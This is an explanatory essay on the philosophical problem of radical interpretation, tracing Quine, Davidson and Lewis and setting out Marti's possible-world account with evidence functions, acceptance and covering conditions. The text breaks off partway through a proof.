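# Radical interpretation and evidence functions: attributing beliefs from what a subject perceives and accepts

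## What is the problem of radical interpretation?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a subject believes, and what the sentences of her language mean, with no prior knowledge of either. The American philosopher Donald Davidson posed the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). He took the idea from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a linguist trying to translate a language without a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language to go by. Marti's University of Amsterdam dissertation, *Interpreting Linguistic Behavior with Possible World Models* (2016), gave the problem a mathematical form. It also made the problem slightly easier by assuming that the interpreter already knows the beliefs the subject gets from perceiving her surroundings, but none of her other beliefs. Marti records these perceptual beliefs in an "evidence function".

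### The circle of belief and meaning

Marti explains the difficulty with a made-up sentence, "Pui pui". Suppose an interpreter knows that it means that it is raining. When the speaker sincerely says "Pui pui", he can conclude that she believes it is raining. Now suppose he doesn't know what the sentence means, but knows what she believes on many occasions. If she says "Pui pui" when she believes it is raining, and never when she doesn't, the sentence very plausibly means that it is raining.

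A radical interpreter knows neither what the speaker's words mean nor what she believes, so he can't use one to work out the other. Suppose the speaker is standing at a window with drops of water on the pane, and she says "Pui pui". The sentence might mean that it is raining, and she might think that it is. It might mean that there are drops on the window, in which case her remark leaves open what she thinks about the rain. It might even mean that the sun is shining, if she is badly wrong about the weather. For almost any meaning the interpreter tries, some belief would explain why she said it. He can't settle the matter by asking her, because he would need to know what his question means in her language and what her answer means.

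Watching the subject for longer is of limited help. An interpreter who hears "Pui pui" on forty wet days and never on a dry one has found a correlation between a sentence and the weather. To infer what the sentence means, he must assume that she notices the weather, which is an assumption about her beliefs. Davidson fills this gap with the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should find the subject largely consistent and largely right. Marti uses the evidence function for this step.

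Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the evidence for a theory of interpretation has to be available to someone who doesn't understand the language, so it cannot include detailed information about what speakers believe and intend. The theory therefore has to interpret a speaker's utterances and specify some of her beliefs at the same time.

The study of choice faces a similar problem, and Marti models his approach on it. If a woman leaves the house in her rain jacket instead of her pullover, she may expect rain, or she may just like the jacket's colour. Her choice depends on both her beliefs and her desires, so nobody can infer one without knowing something about the other. Decision theory connects both to her behaviour with the rule that she picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted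 by how probable she thinks it is. In radical interpretation, meaning takes the place of desire, and what the subject says takes the place of what she chooses.

The analogy is limited because decision theory needs degrees of belief, while Marti's account covers only believing something or not believing it. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet may put on the jacket and still sincerely say that it is not going to rain.

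### What the interpreter may use as evidence

How hard the problem is depends on what the interpreter is allowed to know at the outset, and the main writers disagree about this.

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, tied the meaning of sentences to people's dispositions to respond openly to stimulations that others can also observe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example. A translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess because she would have said that in his place. Once she has worked out which of his words mean yes and no, she can test the guess by pointing at another rabbit, and later at an owl, and asking "Gavagai?" each time. The speaker assents at the rabbit and dissents at the owl.

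These assents and dissents are the translator's only evidence about the language. Quine used them to define the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence as the set of stimulations that prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same stimulations prompt their respective speakers to assent and the same stimulations prompt them to dissent.

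For Quine, a stimulation is something that happens at the sense organs, such as a pattern of light on the eye, so the rabbit itself is not part of the data. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that science itself finds that information about the world reaches people only through their sensory receptors. He also held the much stronger view that there is nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what observable behaviour can reveal. On that view, even a better-informed translator would have no further facts about meaning to find.

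Davidson kept Quine's scenario but changed most of the rest of the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he rejected the special role that Quine gave to simple perceptual stimulations. He also allowed the interpreter richer behavioural evidence, namely that a speaker *holds* a given sentence *true*. An interpreter can notice this attitude without knowing what the sentence means, so it can serve as evidence. Davidson also objected to the goal of translation, because a manual that pairs the speaker's sentences with Finnish ones doesn't help someone who knows no Finnish. He wanted a theory that enables its user to understand the speaker, so he spoke of interpretation instead.

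In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the other classic statement of the problem, and allows far more evidence than either. His interpreter starts with the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and how he would have behaved had things been different. From this the interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. No real interpreter could ever have such data. Lewis uses an imaginary one to ask what makes it the case, given the physical facts, that Karl believes one thing and not another.

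(In Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only being of his kind.)

These positions differ in the kind of evidence they use, so they can't quite be ranked from least evidence to most. In the example of the speaker at her window, Quine's translator works from the light that reaches her eyes and from her assent to "Pui pui". Davidson's interpreter works from the wet pane, which both of them can see, and from the fact that she holds "Pui pui" true. Lewis's interpreter has the physical facts about every particle in her body, but nobody has told him that she holds anything true. He would have to establish that she is making an assertion and has no reason to deceive.

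Lewis therefore treated Davidson's problem as part of his own. We are given Karl's beliefs as Karl would express them in his own language, and we have to work out how to express them in ours and what Karl's sentences mean. Lewis suspected that this part of the problem, taken by itself, might have many solutions, because it leaves out what people do apart from talking.

Like Davidson, Marti starts from which sentences the subject accepts, and he requires that the interpreter's information be publicly available, but not that a physicist could describe it. He then adds the subject's perceptual beliefs. If an interpreter sees a sensible human being walking through the rain and getting wet, he may conclude, before understanding a word she says, that she believes it is raining. This is a concession, because a strictly radical interpreter is supposed to know none of the subject's beliefs. Whether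 it is harmless depends on how an interpreter could learn what the subject's perceptual beliefs are.

### Worlds, beliefs and sentences

To say exactly what an interpreter is looking for, Marti uses possible worlds, a standard tool of logic and formal semantics. The term sounds grander than it is. A *possible world* here is one complete combination of the facts that matter for the case in hand, as the interpreter has listed them. Suppose that all that matters is whether it is raining and whether there are raindrops on the window. Marti uses three worlds:

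- in world *w* it is raining and there are raindrops on the window;
- in world *v* it is not raining but there are still raindrops on the window;
- in world *u* it is not raining and the window is dry.

The list has no world with rain and a dry window, because the interpreter has decided that this combination is not relevant. Every world on the list where it is raining also has drops on the window, so rain implies drops within this model, although logic alone does not establish this implication.

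A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which something is the case. The proposition that it is raining is {*w*}. The proposition that there are raindrops on the window is {*w*, *v*}. With three worlds there are eight propositions, including the empty set and the set of all three.

The subject's *belief set* contains the worlds compatible with everything she believes in a situation. She believes a proposition if it is true in every world of her belief set. Someone with the belief set {*w*} believes that it is raining and that there are drops on the window. Someone with the belief set {*v*, *u*} believes that it is not raining but is unsure whether there are drops on the window. Someone with the belief set {*w*, *v*, *u*} has no opinion about the rain or the drops, but still believes that if it is raining, there are drops. Someone with an empty belief set would believe every proposition, and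 an interpreter would not normally expect to find anyone in that state.

The model gives no information about anything the interpreter left off the list, such as whether the subject thinks she has an umbrella in her bag. It also makes the idealising assumption that a subject who believes a proposition believes everything it implies, which is not true of real people.

An *interpretation function* similarly represents meanings by assigning each sentence of the subject's language a proposition, the set of worlds in which that sentence is true. If she speaks ordinary English, the function assigns {*w*} to "It is raining" and {*w*, *v*} to "There are raindrops on the window". The sentences themselves are just sounds or strings of letters, so a string like "Pui pui" could be used instead.

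The belief set and the interpretation function are theoretical, and nobody observes them. *Acceptance*, Marti's counterpart to Davidson's holding true, connects them to behaviour. A subject accepts a sentence if she would sincerely assert it, or would say yes if asked it as a question. Acceptance is an attitude to a sentence, whereas belief, as Marti uses the word, is an attitude to a proposition. He does not analyse acceptance further, and links it to belief by the *acceptance principle*: a subject accepts a sentence if and only if she believes the proposition the sentence expresses. In symbols, with *B* for the belief set and *I*(*s*) for the proposition that sentence *s* expresses, she accepts *s* exactly when *B* ⊆ *I*(*s*), that is, when every world in *B* is in *I*(*s*).

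An English speaker whose belief set is {*w*, *v*} has noticed the drops on the window but doesn't know whether it is still raining. To find out whether she accepts a sentence, an interpreter checks whether the sentence is true in both *w* and *v*.

| Sentence | Worlds where it is true | Does she accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining. | *w* | No: false in *v* |
| There are raindrops on the window. | *w*, *v* | Yes |
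| It is not raining. | *v*, *u* | No: false in *w* |
| There are no raindrops on the window. | *u* | No: false in *w* and *v* |
| It is not raining but there are raindrops on the window. | *v* | No: false in *w* |
| If it is raining, there are raindrops on the window. | *w*, *v*, *u* | Yes |

Of the two simple sentences she accepts only the one about the drops. She accepts neither "It is raining" nor "It is not raining", so a refusal to accept a sentence is not the same thing as accepting its negation. (The longer sentences in the table presuppose that the interpreter has a hypothesis about which of her words work like "not", "but" and "if". Marti assumes this throughout and admits that he has no idea how to do without it.)

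This calculation runs from beliefs and meanings to behaviour. The radical interpreter has to run it backwards, and the same three worlds show why that is hard. A second language could sound just like English but use "It is raining" to mean that there are raindrops on the window, and "There are raindrops on the window" to mean that there are drops but no rain. Its interpretation function assigns {*w*, *v*} to the first sentence and {*v*} to the second. Anna speaks English and believes that it is raining, so her belief set is {*w*}. Beate speaks the other language and believes that the rain has stopped but the drops are still there, so her belief set is {*v*}. Both sentences are true in *w* in English and in *v* in Beate's language, so both women accept both sentences. An interpreter who knows only which of the two sentences each woman accepts cannot tell that Anna believes it is raining and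 Beate believes it is not.

Marti judges accounts of interpretation by three requirements. The *variety requirement* is that an account should interpret every linguistic behaviour that a subject might plausibly show. The *determinacy requirement* is that at most one model (a combination of beliefs and meanings) should fit a given behaviour. The *little-input requirement* is that the account should presuppose only knowledge that a radical interpreter could have.

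Anna and Beate are a problem for determinacy because two very different models fit the same behaviour. An interpreter who already knew all their beliefs could tell them apart, but the little-input requirement rules out relying on that kind of knowledge.

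## How does Davidson's interpreter get started?

The principle of charity lets Davidson's interpreter make a general assumption about a speaker's beliefs before knowing any particular one. When it is plainly raining, the interpreter can assume that the speaker believes it is raining, then ask what she might mean by the sentences she holds true at that moment.

*Radical Interpretation* begins with a man called Kurt, who says "Es regnet". As Eelink (2014), in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, explains, Davidson asks two questions about him. What could an interpreter know that would enable her to understand Kurt's words? And how could she come to know it? Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, gives Davidson's answer in brief. She could know a suitable truth theory for Kurt's language, and her evidence for it would be the sentences that Kurt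 holds true, or would prefer to be true, in various circumstances. (The preferences belong to a later version of the theory, which also covers desire.)

### Truth theories as theories of meaning

The interpreter needs more than a list of sentences with their meanings, because Kurt can understand sentences that nobody has used before. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, traces Davidson's work on meaning to this observation. People have finite minds and take time to learn each new word or grammatical rule, yet there is no limit to the number of sentences they can understand. They must therefore understand sentences from their parts, and a theory of their language has to show how they do so.

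Davidson found his model in the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for the formal languages of logic. Tarski's test for such a definition, Convention T, is that it must imply, for every sentence *s* of the language, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* translates *s*. Philosophers call these statements *T-sentences*. In a natural language, the truth of a sentence can depend on who says it and when, so a T-sentence for German has to mention the speaker and the time:

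> "Es regnet" is true when a speaker *x* says it at a time *t* if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

The theory itself is a short list of rules from which the T-sentences follow. Ludwig gives an example for a scrap of French. Slightly simplified, its rules are:

1. "Marie" refers to Mary.
2. "Jean" refers to John.
3. A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person named is sleeping.
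4. A name followed by "aime" and another name is true if and only if the first person named loves the second.
5. "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
6. Two sentences joined by "et" are true if and only if both are true.

Take the sentence "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie". By rule 5, it is true if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true. By rule 4, "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if the person "Jean" refers to loves the person "Marie" refers to. By rules 1 and 2, these people are John and Mary. So the whole sentence is true if and only if it is not the case that John loves Mary. Each step shows what one French expression contributes. The six rules cover infinitely many sentences, because a speaker can apply rules 5 and 6 to sentences already built with them.

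None of these rules pairs a word with an object that is its meaning. In *Truth and Meaning* (1967), Davidson argued that a theory of meaning doesn't need such objects. A word must systematically affect the meanings of the sentences it occurs in, and a rule can state that effect directly.

Tarski could take translation for granted because he wanted to define truth for languages whose sentences he already understood. Davidson wanted to explain meaning, so he instead treated truth as already understood and, in 1973, required only that the T-sentences be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson's philosophy of language describes an obvious problem with this requirement. Because snow is white and grass is green, "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" and "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" are both true, but only the first would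 help anyone understand German.

Davidson replied that the rules for "Schnee" and "weiss" also have to work in every other sentence that contains those words. A theory that treats "Schnee" as a word for grass would make "Das ist Schnee" false when a German says it while pointing at snow. He also regarded T-sentences as laws, which have to hold even in circumstances that never arise. If snow were black and grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, but according to the T-sentence about grass it would be true.

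These replies still allow subtler cases in which a T-sentence fails to give the meaning. Ludwig credits J. A. Foster and Brian Loar, who both published in 1976, with showing this. Suppose someone adds a permanent truth to one of the rules, so that the rule for "dort" requires both that the person named is sleeping and that 2 + 2 = 4. Every T-sentence that follows from it would be true, whatever anyone points at and whatever might have happened, but "Marie dort" has nothing to do with arithmetic.

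(In Marti's possible-world models the addition makes no difference, because 2 + 2 = 4 in every world, and the set of worlds in which Marie is sleeping stays the same. His account avoids the problem by using a coarser notion of meaning.)

Davidson responded by relying more on the evidence. He proposed that a truth theory gives the meanings of a speaker's sentences if its T-sentences, taken together, best fit the evidence about what native speakers hold true. Ludwig thinks this conflates Davidson's two questions, what an interpreter needs to know and how she could know it. If she needs to know that a radical interpreter has confirmed the theory, then the second question becomes how she could check another interpreter's work. Ludwig suggests separating the goal from the method. The interpreter's goal is a theory whose T-sentences translate the speaker's sentences, and we can then ask whether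 her evidence is good enough to find one.

### From sentences held true to a theory of the language

The interpreter's evidence consists of the sentences Kurt holds true. Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson* defines holding a sentence true as believing that it is true. The evidence therefore includes some of Kurt's beliefs, but only beliefs that particular sentences are true.

Holding a sentence true is also different from uttering it. Kurt might say "Es regnet" without believing it, to get out of a walk, or he might hold it true all afternoon and say nothing. According to Eelink, Davidson thought it essential to language that people can use an utterance with one meaning for many purposes. Davidson assumed that the interpreter could work out from behaviour which sentences Kurt holds true.

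The interpreter uses this evidence to look for the logical structure of the language. Suppose Kurt never holds true both "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht", though he sometimes holds neither true, and that he holds "Es regnet und es ist kalt" true exactly when he holds each half true. Then "nicht" is a good candidate for "not" and "und" for "and". She can notice these patterns before she knows what any of the sentences is about. Marti takes this step for granted.

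The interpreter next turns to sentences that Kurt holds true at some times and not at others, and compares them with what is happening nearby. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out the reasoning for Quine's "Gavagai". For Kurt's sentence it would run as follows:

- *Observation:* Kurt is a German speaker, he holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near Kurt on Saturday at noon.
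- *Generalisation:* A German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.
- *T-sentence:* "Es regnet" is true when a German speaker says it at a time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.

Many observations, on wet days and dry ones, support the generalisation. It will have exceptions, because people sleep through showers and sit in rooms without windows, so the interpreter looks for a strong tendency. To get from the generalisation to the T-sentence, she replaces "holds true" with "is true". Observations alone don't justify this replacement, because if German speakers were always wrong about the weather, the generalisation could be correct and the T-sentence false. She has to assume that they are mostly right about whether it is raining.

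An interpreter who uses observations of several people must also assume that they speak alike. Davidson often wrote as if the interpreter were studying a whole community, but in his more careful statements the subject is one person over a limited time. On that view, what Kurt's neighbours hold true is evidence about Kurt only to the extent that they use their words as he does.

In the encyclopedia's example, the interpreter generalises that a speaker holds "Gavagai" true if and only if there is a rabbit *visible* to the speaker. "Visible" belongs in the evidence, because a rabbit behind a wall will not prompt anyone to hold the sentence true. But the encyclopedia also keeps the word in the T-sentence, which makes "Gavagai" a sentence about visible rabbits. A speaker who guessed correctly that a rabbit was behind the wall could then not use it to say something true. If the sentence is simply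 about rabbits, the interpreter has to drop "visible" when she writes the T-sentence, which requires her to distinguish what a speaker can perceive from what the speaker's sentence is about.

Many other sentences have little to do with present surroundings, such as remarks about last winter or the price of bread. To interpret these, the interpreter splits the sentences she has tentatively interpreted into words, writes rules for the words, and derives T-sentences for other sentences that contain them. Then she checks whether Kurt holds true the sentences the theory would lead her to expect.

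When he doesn't, she can change a rule or conclude that Kurt has made a mistake. Suppose that on a dry day a neighbour's sprinkler is hitting the window and Kurt holds "Es regnet" true. Perhaps the sentence only means that there is water on the glass. But if he steps outside, looks up and no longer holds it true, it makes better sense to conclude that it means that it is raining and the sprinkler fooled him. On Ludwig's description, the interpreter may later count as false some beliefs she first treated as true, and she keeps adjusting the theory until it fits the evidence as well as it can. The evidence therefore bears on the theory as a whole, and she never tests a T-sentence entirely by itself.

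### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson took the name "principle of charity" from Quine, who had suggested that when a foreigner's assertion looks startlingly false, the likely explanation is a hidden difference of language. The name is a little misleading, because the interpreter isn't being kind to the speaker. In later work Davidson split the principle into *coherence* and *correspondence*.

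Coherence is the assumption that the speaker reasons according to the laws of logic. The interpreter needs it to find the speaker's words for "not" and "and", because someone who held sentences true and false without regard for consistency would leave no pattern by which to recognise a negation. Davidson thought that nobody could speak a language or have thoughts without being largely rational, so he did not regard coherence as a guess about how clever a particular speaker is. In his view, if an interpreter could find no consistency in someone's behaviour, there would be nothing to interpret.

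Correspondence is the assumption that the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in the speaker's place. It applies above all to what is evident in their shared surroundings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is misleading to describe the aim as the greatest possible agreement between the two, though Davidson sometimes wrote that way. If Kurt is sitting with his back to a soundproof window, the interpreter should not credit him with believing that it is raining just because she can see the rain. She should also use what she has learned about his history and psychology, and attribute a false belief to him when that is more reasonable. Ludwig notes that this brings correspondence closer to Richard Grandy's "principle of humanity" (1973), on which an interpreter should expect others to think much as she does, even when that leads them into error.

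Anna and Beate, who accepted the same two sentences on one occasion, show why the interpreter needs correspondence. Anna speaks ordinary English, but Beate's "It is raining" means that there are drops on the window, and her "There are raindrops on the window" means that there are drops but no rain. Suppose that an interpreter watches each of them in all three kinds of weather, and that both women can see what it is like outside.

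| What is evident | Anna holds true | Beate holds true |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and drops on the window | both sentences | only "It is raining" |
| Drops on the window but no rain | only "There are raindrops on the window" | both sentences |
| No rain and a dry window | neither | neither |

The records differ, and if both women believe what they can see, the interpreter can infer what each means. Anna's "It is raining" correlates with rain, and Beate's with drops on the window, whether or not rain is still falling.

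Without the assumption that the women are right about the weather, Beate's record would also fit a quite different interpretation. She might mean that it is raining when she says "There are raindrops on the window", and mean that there are drops when she says "It is raining". She would then have to mistake rain for mere wet glass, and wet glass for rain, every time. Coherence does not exclude this interpretation, because her beliefs would be consistent on each occasion, so only correspondence excludes it. Anna's record has a deviant interpretation of the same kind.

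So far the argument concerns what an interpreter has to assume, but Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that being largely right about one's surroundings is part of being a speaker. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, compares this to Kant's transcendental arguments, in which one starts from something people plainly have, such as thoughts, and asks what must be true for them to have it. If Davidson is right, any one of Kurt's beliefs may be false, but his beliefs about the world around him can't all be false.

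The interpreter's need to assume that Kurt is mostly right does not by itself show that he is. A detective may need to assume that the butler is honest in order to solve a case, but the butler may still be lying. Davidson could conclude that Kurt is mostly right because he held, like Quine, that there are no facts about meaning beyond those available to a radical interpreter. Ludwig points out that if there were further facts about meaning, the interpreter's need for charity would not be enough to justify it.

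Davidson also argued from what Eelink calls his causal theory of content, rather than from what interpreters need. On this theory, a perceptual belief is about whatever typically causes it. If rain typically causes a certain belief of Kurt's, the belief is about rain, and it will usually be true when he has it. This gives the interpreter a reason to expect perceptual beliefs to be true. But every belief has many causes, so the theory needs a way to pick out the one the belief is about.

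### Triangulation

Several events regularly precede Kurt's belief that it is raining: clouds form, water falls, light reaches his eyes and signals travel along his nerves. In essays published in 1991, Davidson proposed to pick out the cause that determines the belief's content by adding another person. Kurt and the interpreter stand in the same street, both react to something, and each notices the other's reaction. The common cause of their reactions, the rain, gives Kurt's belief its content. Davidson called this *triangulation*, because the two people and the object they both respond to form a triangle.

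In the 1973 procedure, the interpreter finds out what Kurt thinks. Triangulation gives other people a larger role. Davidson held that if someone did not communicate with anyone, there would be no fact of the matter about what their beliefs are about, so a creature that had always lived alone could not have thoughts. Eelink defends this argument but acknowledges that it has drawn much criticism.

Requiring a common cause rules out some candidates. Kurt's belief is not about the light on his retina, since the interpreter is affected by light on her own retina, not his. But the requirement can leave more than one candidate. Ludwig imagines two people watching the news on television. Their similar reactions have common causes on the screen, inside the set, in the signal from the station, in the newsroom, in satellites and in some distant trouble spot. Triangulation does not settle which of these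 they are thinking about.

People have no trouble with this in everyday life because they are interested in similar things. An interpreter who watched a report about a flood would naturally suppose that Kurt was thinking about the flood. Ludwig considers this remedy and concludes that it gives up something that mattered to Davidson, who wanted behaviour, observed from outside, to be enough to determine what people mean. The interpreter would also be relying on her own experience of what strikes a human being as interesting. This doesn't matter if she only wants to understand Kurt, but it undermines Davidson's claim that the outside observer's standpoint is the fundamental one.

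### How much the interpreter has to know beforehand

At the start, the interpreter knows that Kurt has beliefs and speaks a language, and she knows which sentences he holds true on which occasions. Apart from his beliefs about which sentences are true, she knows none of his beliefs, whether about rain, rabbits or anything else. This respects the limit on evidence in *Belief and the basis of meaning*.

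She adds to this evidence her own logic and knowledge of the surroundings (including which way Kurt is facing), and the two parts of charity. Together these give her, for each occasion, a provisional list of Kurt's beliefs, namely whatever is evident from where he is. She does not need to know any of his other beliefs in advance.

Marti's interpreter starts with such a list, given by the evidence function, which is in principle a larger input than Davidson allows. In practice the two interpreters might well write down nearly the same list, but Marti's holds it fixed, while Davidson's can remove an item if the theory as a whole works better without it, as she did with the sprinkler.

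Several other parts of Marti's account have counterparts in Davidson's. Marti also uses a *plausibility order*, a ranking of worlds by how plausible the subject finds them, to get from the subject's perceptual beliefs to the rest of her beliefs.

| Marti's account | Closest counterpart in Davidson | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Holding true | Marti leaves acceptance unanalysed; holding true is a belief about a sentence |
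| Acceptance principle | Speakers generally hold true the sentences that express their beliefs | Davidson allows exceptions |
| Situation | The occasion on which a speaker holds a sentence true | Very little |
| Interpretation function | The T-sentences of a truth theory | T-sentences state conditions in the interpreter's own words and do not assign sets of worlds |
| Evidence function | Correspondence, applied to what is evident around the speaker | Davidson has an assumption the interpreter can override, and no function |
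| Plausibility order | None | The interpreter judges what it would be reasonable for the speaker to believe |

T-sentences and the interpretation function serve the same purpose, but Davidson would not have accepted Marti's use of possible worlds. He wanted theories of meaning to avoid them, along with other objects that play no part in how people learn a language by watching one another.

Davidson's account has no counterpart to the plausibility order because he never formalised the step from what a speaker perceives to what else she believes. A woman who sees drops on her window may conclude that it is raining, or she may remember the neighbour's sprinkler and conclude nothing. The interpreter decides between these possibilities by asking which makes better sense of everything else the woman holds true.

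## What can be worked out if all of a subject's beliefs are known in advance?

If an interpreter knows everything a subject believes about the relevant facts on enough different occasions, he can work out what her sentences mean by noting which ones she accepts on each occasion. No real interpreter knows that much, but Marti starts with this easier problem because the reasoning is simple and he can then ask how much of that knowledge the interpreter could do without.

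### Why acceptance alone is not enough

Suppose an interpreter has a complete list of the sentences a woman accepts on one occasion and knows nothing else about her. He does not know which of her words work like "not" or "and", so he treats every sentence as an *atomic sentence*, a unit without parts. He looks for a model (a list of worlds, a belief set and an interpretation function) on which she would accept exactly the sentences on his list.

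He can always find one using only a single world, *w*. He gives her the belief set {*w*}, then assigns the proposition {*w*} to every sentence she accepts and the empty set to every other sentence. By the acceptance principle, she then accepts exactly the sentences that are true in *w*, which are the ones on the list. The same method would work for a list drawn up by tossing a coin for each sentence.

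Nothing in this model settles what *w* is like. The interpreter could describe it as a world in which it is raining, in which case the woman believes that it is raining, or equally well as a world in which the sun is shining. Both descriptions fit the list, so he has learned nothing about what she believes or what her sentences mean.

A hypothesis about which of her words mean "not", "and" and "or" helps him surprisingly little. The sentences she accepts must then include everything that follows from them logically, and Marti proves that any list with this property has a model. But each world in the proof is a set of the woman's sentences that forms a complete and consistent story in her language, and "Pui pui" is true in the worlds that contain it. Someone who doesn't understand the language can't tell from this whether it is raining in any of them.

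Marti compares the problem to Hilary Putnam's paradox about how words refer to objects. Marti's version concerns whole sentences and the propositions they express.

The interpreter can avoid it by describing the worlds in his own words before he starts. If he uses the earlier list, for instance, he knows that it is raining only in *w* and that the window is dry only in *u*. He then needs information that connects the woman to these worlds. He might know in advance which of them make her sentences true, which amounts to knowing her meanings, or which of them she considers possible, which amounts to knowing her beliefs.

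### Knowing the meanings or knowing the beliefs

Suppose the interpreter knows that one of the woman's sentences, *p*, means that it is raining, and another, *q*, means that there are raindrops on the window. She accepts *q* but not *p*. Her belief set must then be either {*w*, *v*}, in which case she is unsure whether it is raining, or {*v*}, in which case she believes that the rain has stopped. If the interpreter can recognise her word for "not", he can tell which by checking whether she accepts "not *p*".

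This is a good way to find out what someone believes, and Marti thinks logicians who study belief usually proceed this way. He rejects it as an account of interpretation because of where the knowledge of meanings would have to come from.

If the meanings of the woman's sentences depend only on her own linguistic behaviour, the interpreter must work them out. An account on which he knows them from the start violates the little-input requirement.

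The meanings might instead depend on something else, such as the causal history of her words or the way her neighbours use them. The interpreter could perhaps look into that beforehand, but the woman may not know about it. Marti's example is the sentence "The morning star is the evening star". Suppose both names refer to the same object in every possible world. The sentence is then true in every world, so every belief set is included in the proposition it expresses, and the model implies that she accepts it on all occasions. But if she has never heard that the morning star is the evening star, she won't accept it, and no belief set could account for her behaviour. This violates the variety requirement.

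Meanings might also depend partly on the subject's behaviour and partly on outside facts. Marti expects this view to face both difficulties, though he doesn't work this out. For the rest of the dissertation he assumes that only her behaviour constrains what her sentences mean. This is a large assumption for anyone who thinks a community helps fix the meanings of its members' words, and Marti concedes in his conclusion that he made it hastily.

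Giving the interpreter all of the woman's beliefs also violates the requirement that the interpreter start with little input. Marti prefers this starting point because he can later weaken it by assuming that the interpreter knows only her perceptual beliefs, which the evidence function records.

(He also mentions a different remedy, which he takes from Lewis. An interpreter could prefer interpretations on which her sentences express natural facts, such as that it is raining, over ones on which they express arbitrary sets of worlds. He leaves this for further work.)

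### Narrowing down a meaning

Now suppose the interpreter knows the beliefs. The woman is standing in heavy rain, with water running down her face and her coat getting wet, so he gives her the belief set {*w*}. She accepts "Pui pui", or *p* for short. By the acceptance principle, *p* is true in *w*. Her acceptance gives no information about *v* and *u*, because she has ruled those worlds out. *p* could be true or false in each of them, which leaves four possible meanings:

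- {*w*}: it is raining;
- {*w*, *v*}: there are raindrops on the window;
- {*w*, *u*}: it is raining or the window is dry;
- {*w*, *v*, *u*}: something that is true in every world on the list, such as that if it is raining, there are raindrops on the window.

Later the interpreter finds her sunbathing on a beach. She believes that it is not raining and has no view about whether there are drops on a distant window, so her belief set is {*v*, *u*}. She no longer accepts *p*, so *p* must be false in at least one of *v* and *u*, which rules out {*w*, *v*, *u*}. Suppose she also accepts "not *p*". Then *p* is false in both *v* and *u*, and the only meaning left is {*w*}, so "Pui pui" means that it is raining.

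| What the interpreter observes | Her belief set | Meanings of *p* that remain |
|---|---|---|
| In the rain, she accepts *p* | {*w*} | {*w*}, {*w*, *v*}, {*w*, *u*}, {*w*, *v*, *u*} |
| On the beach, she does not accept *p* | {*v*, *u*} | {*w*}, {*w*, *v*}, {*w*, *u*} |
| On the beach, she accepts "not *p*" | {*v*, *u*} | {*w*} |

How much the interpreter learns from a single observation depends on how firm the subject's opinions are. If there are *n* worlds on the list and *k* of them are in her belief set, then 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> propositions are compatible with her accepting a sentence. In the rain, with *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, that is four out of eight. If she had no opinions, only one would remain, because she would accept only sentences true in every world. If she does not accept a sentence, that rules out those 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> propositions instead, so the interpreter learns most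 from it when her opinions are firm.

An interpreter who can't yet recognise "not" could reach the same result by watching her on two more occasions. On the first, she stands at the window just after the rain has stopped. Her belief set is {*v*} and she doesn't accept *p*, which removes {*w*, *v*}. On the second, the drops have dried. Her belief set is {*u*} and she still doesn't accept *p*, which removes {*w*, *u*}.

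All this relies on "Pui pui" meaning the same on the beach as in the rain. If its meaning could change between occasions, nothing she did on the beach would help interpret what she accepted in the rain. Marti therefore lets beliefs vary between situations and holds the interpretation function fixed. People sometimes change what they mean by a word, and he acknowledges that it would be good to have a theory of when this happens.

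To state the account in general, Marti uses a *belief function* *b*, which gives the subject's belief set *b*(*s*) for each situation *s*. A second function, *a*, records her linguistic behaviour by giving the set *a*(*s*) of sentences she accepts in *s*. In the example, *b* assigns {*w*} to the rainy situation and {*v*, *u*} to the beach. An interpretation function *I* fits her behaviour if, for every situation *s* and every sentence *p*:

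> *p* is in *a*(*s*) if and only if *b*(*s*) ⊆ *I*(*p*).

The belief function records what she believes, whether or not it is true. If a sprinkler has fooled her into thinking that it is raining, her belief set is still {*w*}, and the interpreter reasons as he did when she was out in the rain. Because he already knows her beliefs, he doesn't need to assume that she is right about the weather. Davidson's interpreter needs that part of charity to work out what she believes.

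### When an interpretation exists

There may be no interpretation function that fits both a given belief function and a record of what the subject accepts. For atomic sentences, Marti found the exact condition under which one exists.

A group of situations *T* *covers* a situation *s* if every world in the belief set for *s* is also in the belief set for at least one situation in *T*. The *simple covering condition* is that whenever *T* covers *s*, the subject accepts in *s* every sentence that she accepts in all the situations in *T*. In symbols, with the union and the intersection running over all situations *t* in *T*:

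> if *b*(*s*) ⊆ ⋃ *b*(*t*), then ⋂ *a*(*t*) ⊆ *a*(*s*).

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose that some interpretation function *I* fits her behaviour, that *T* covers *s*, and that she accepts *p* in every situation in *T*.

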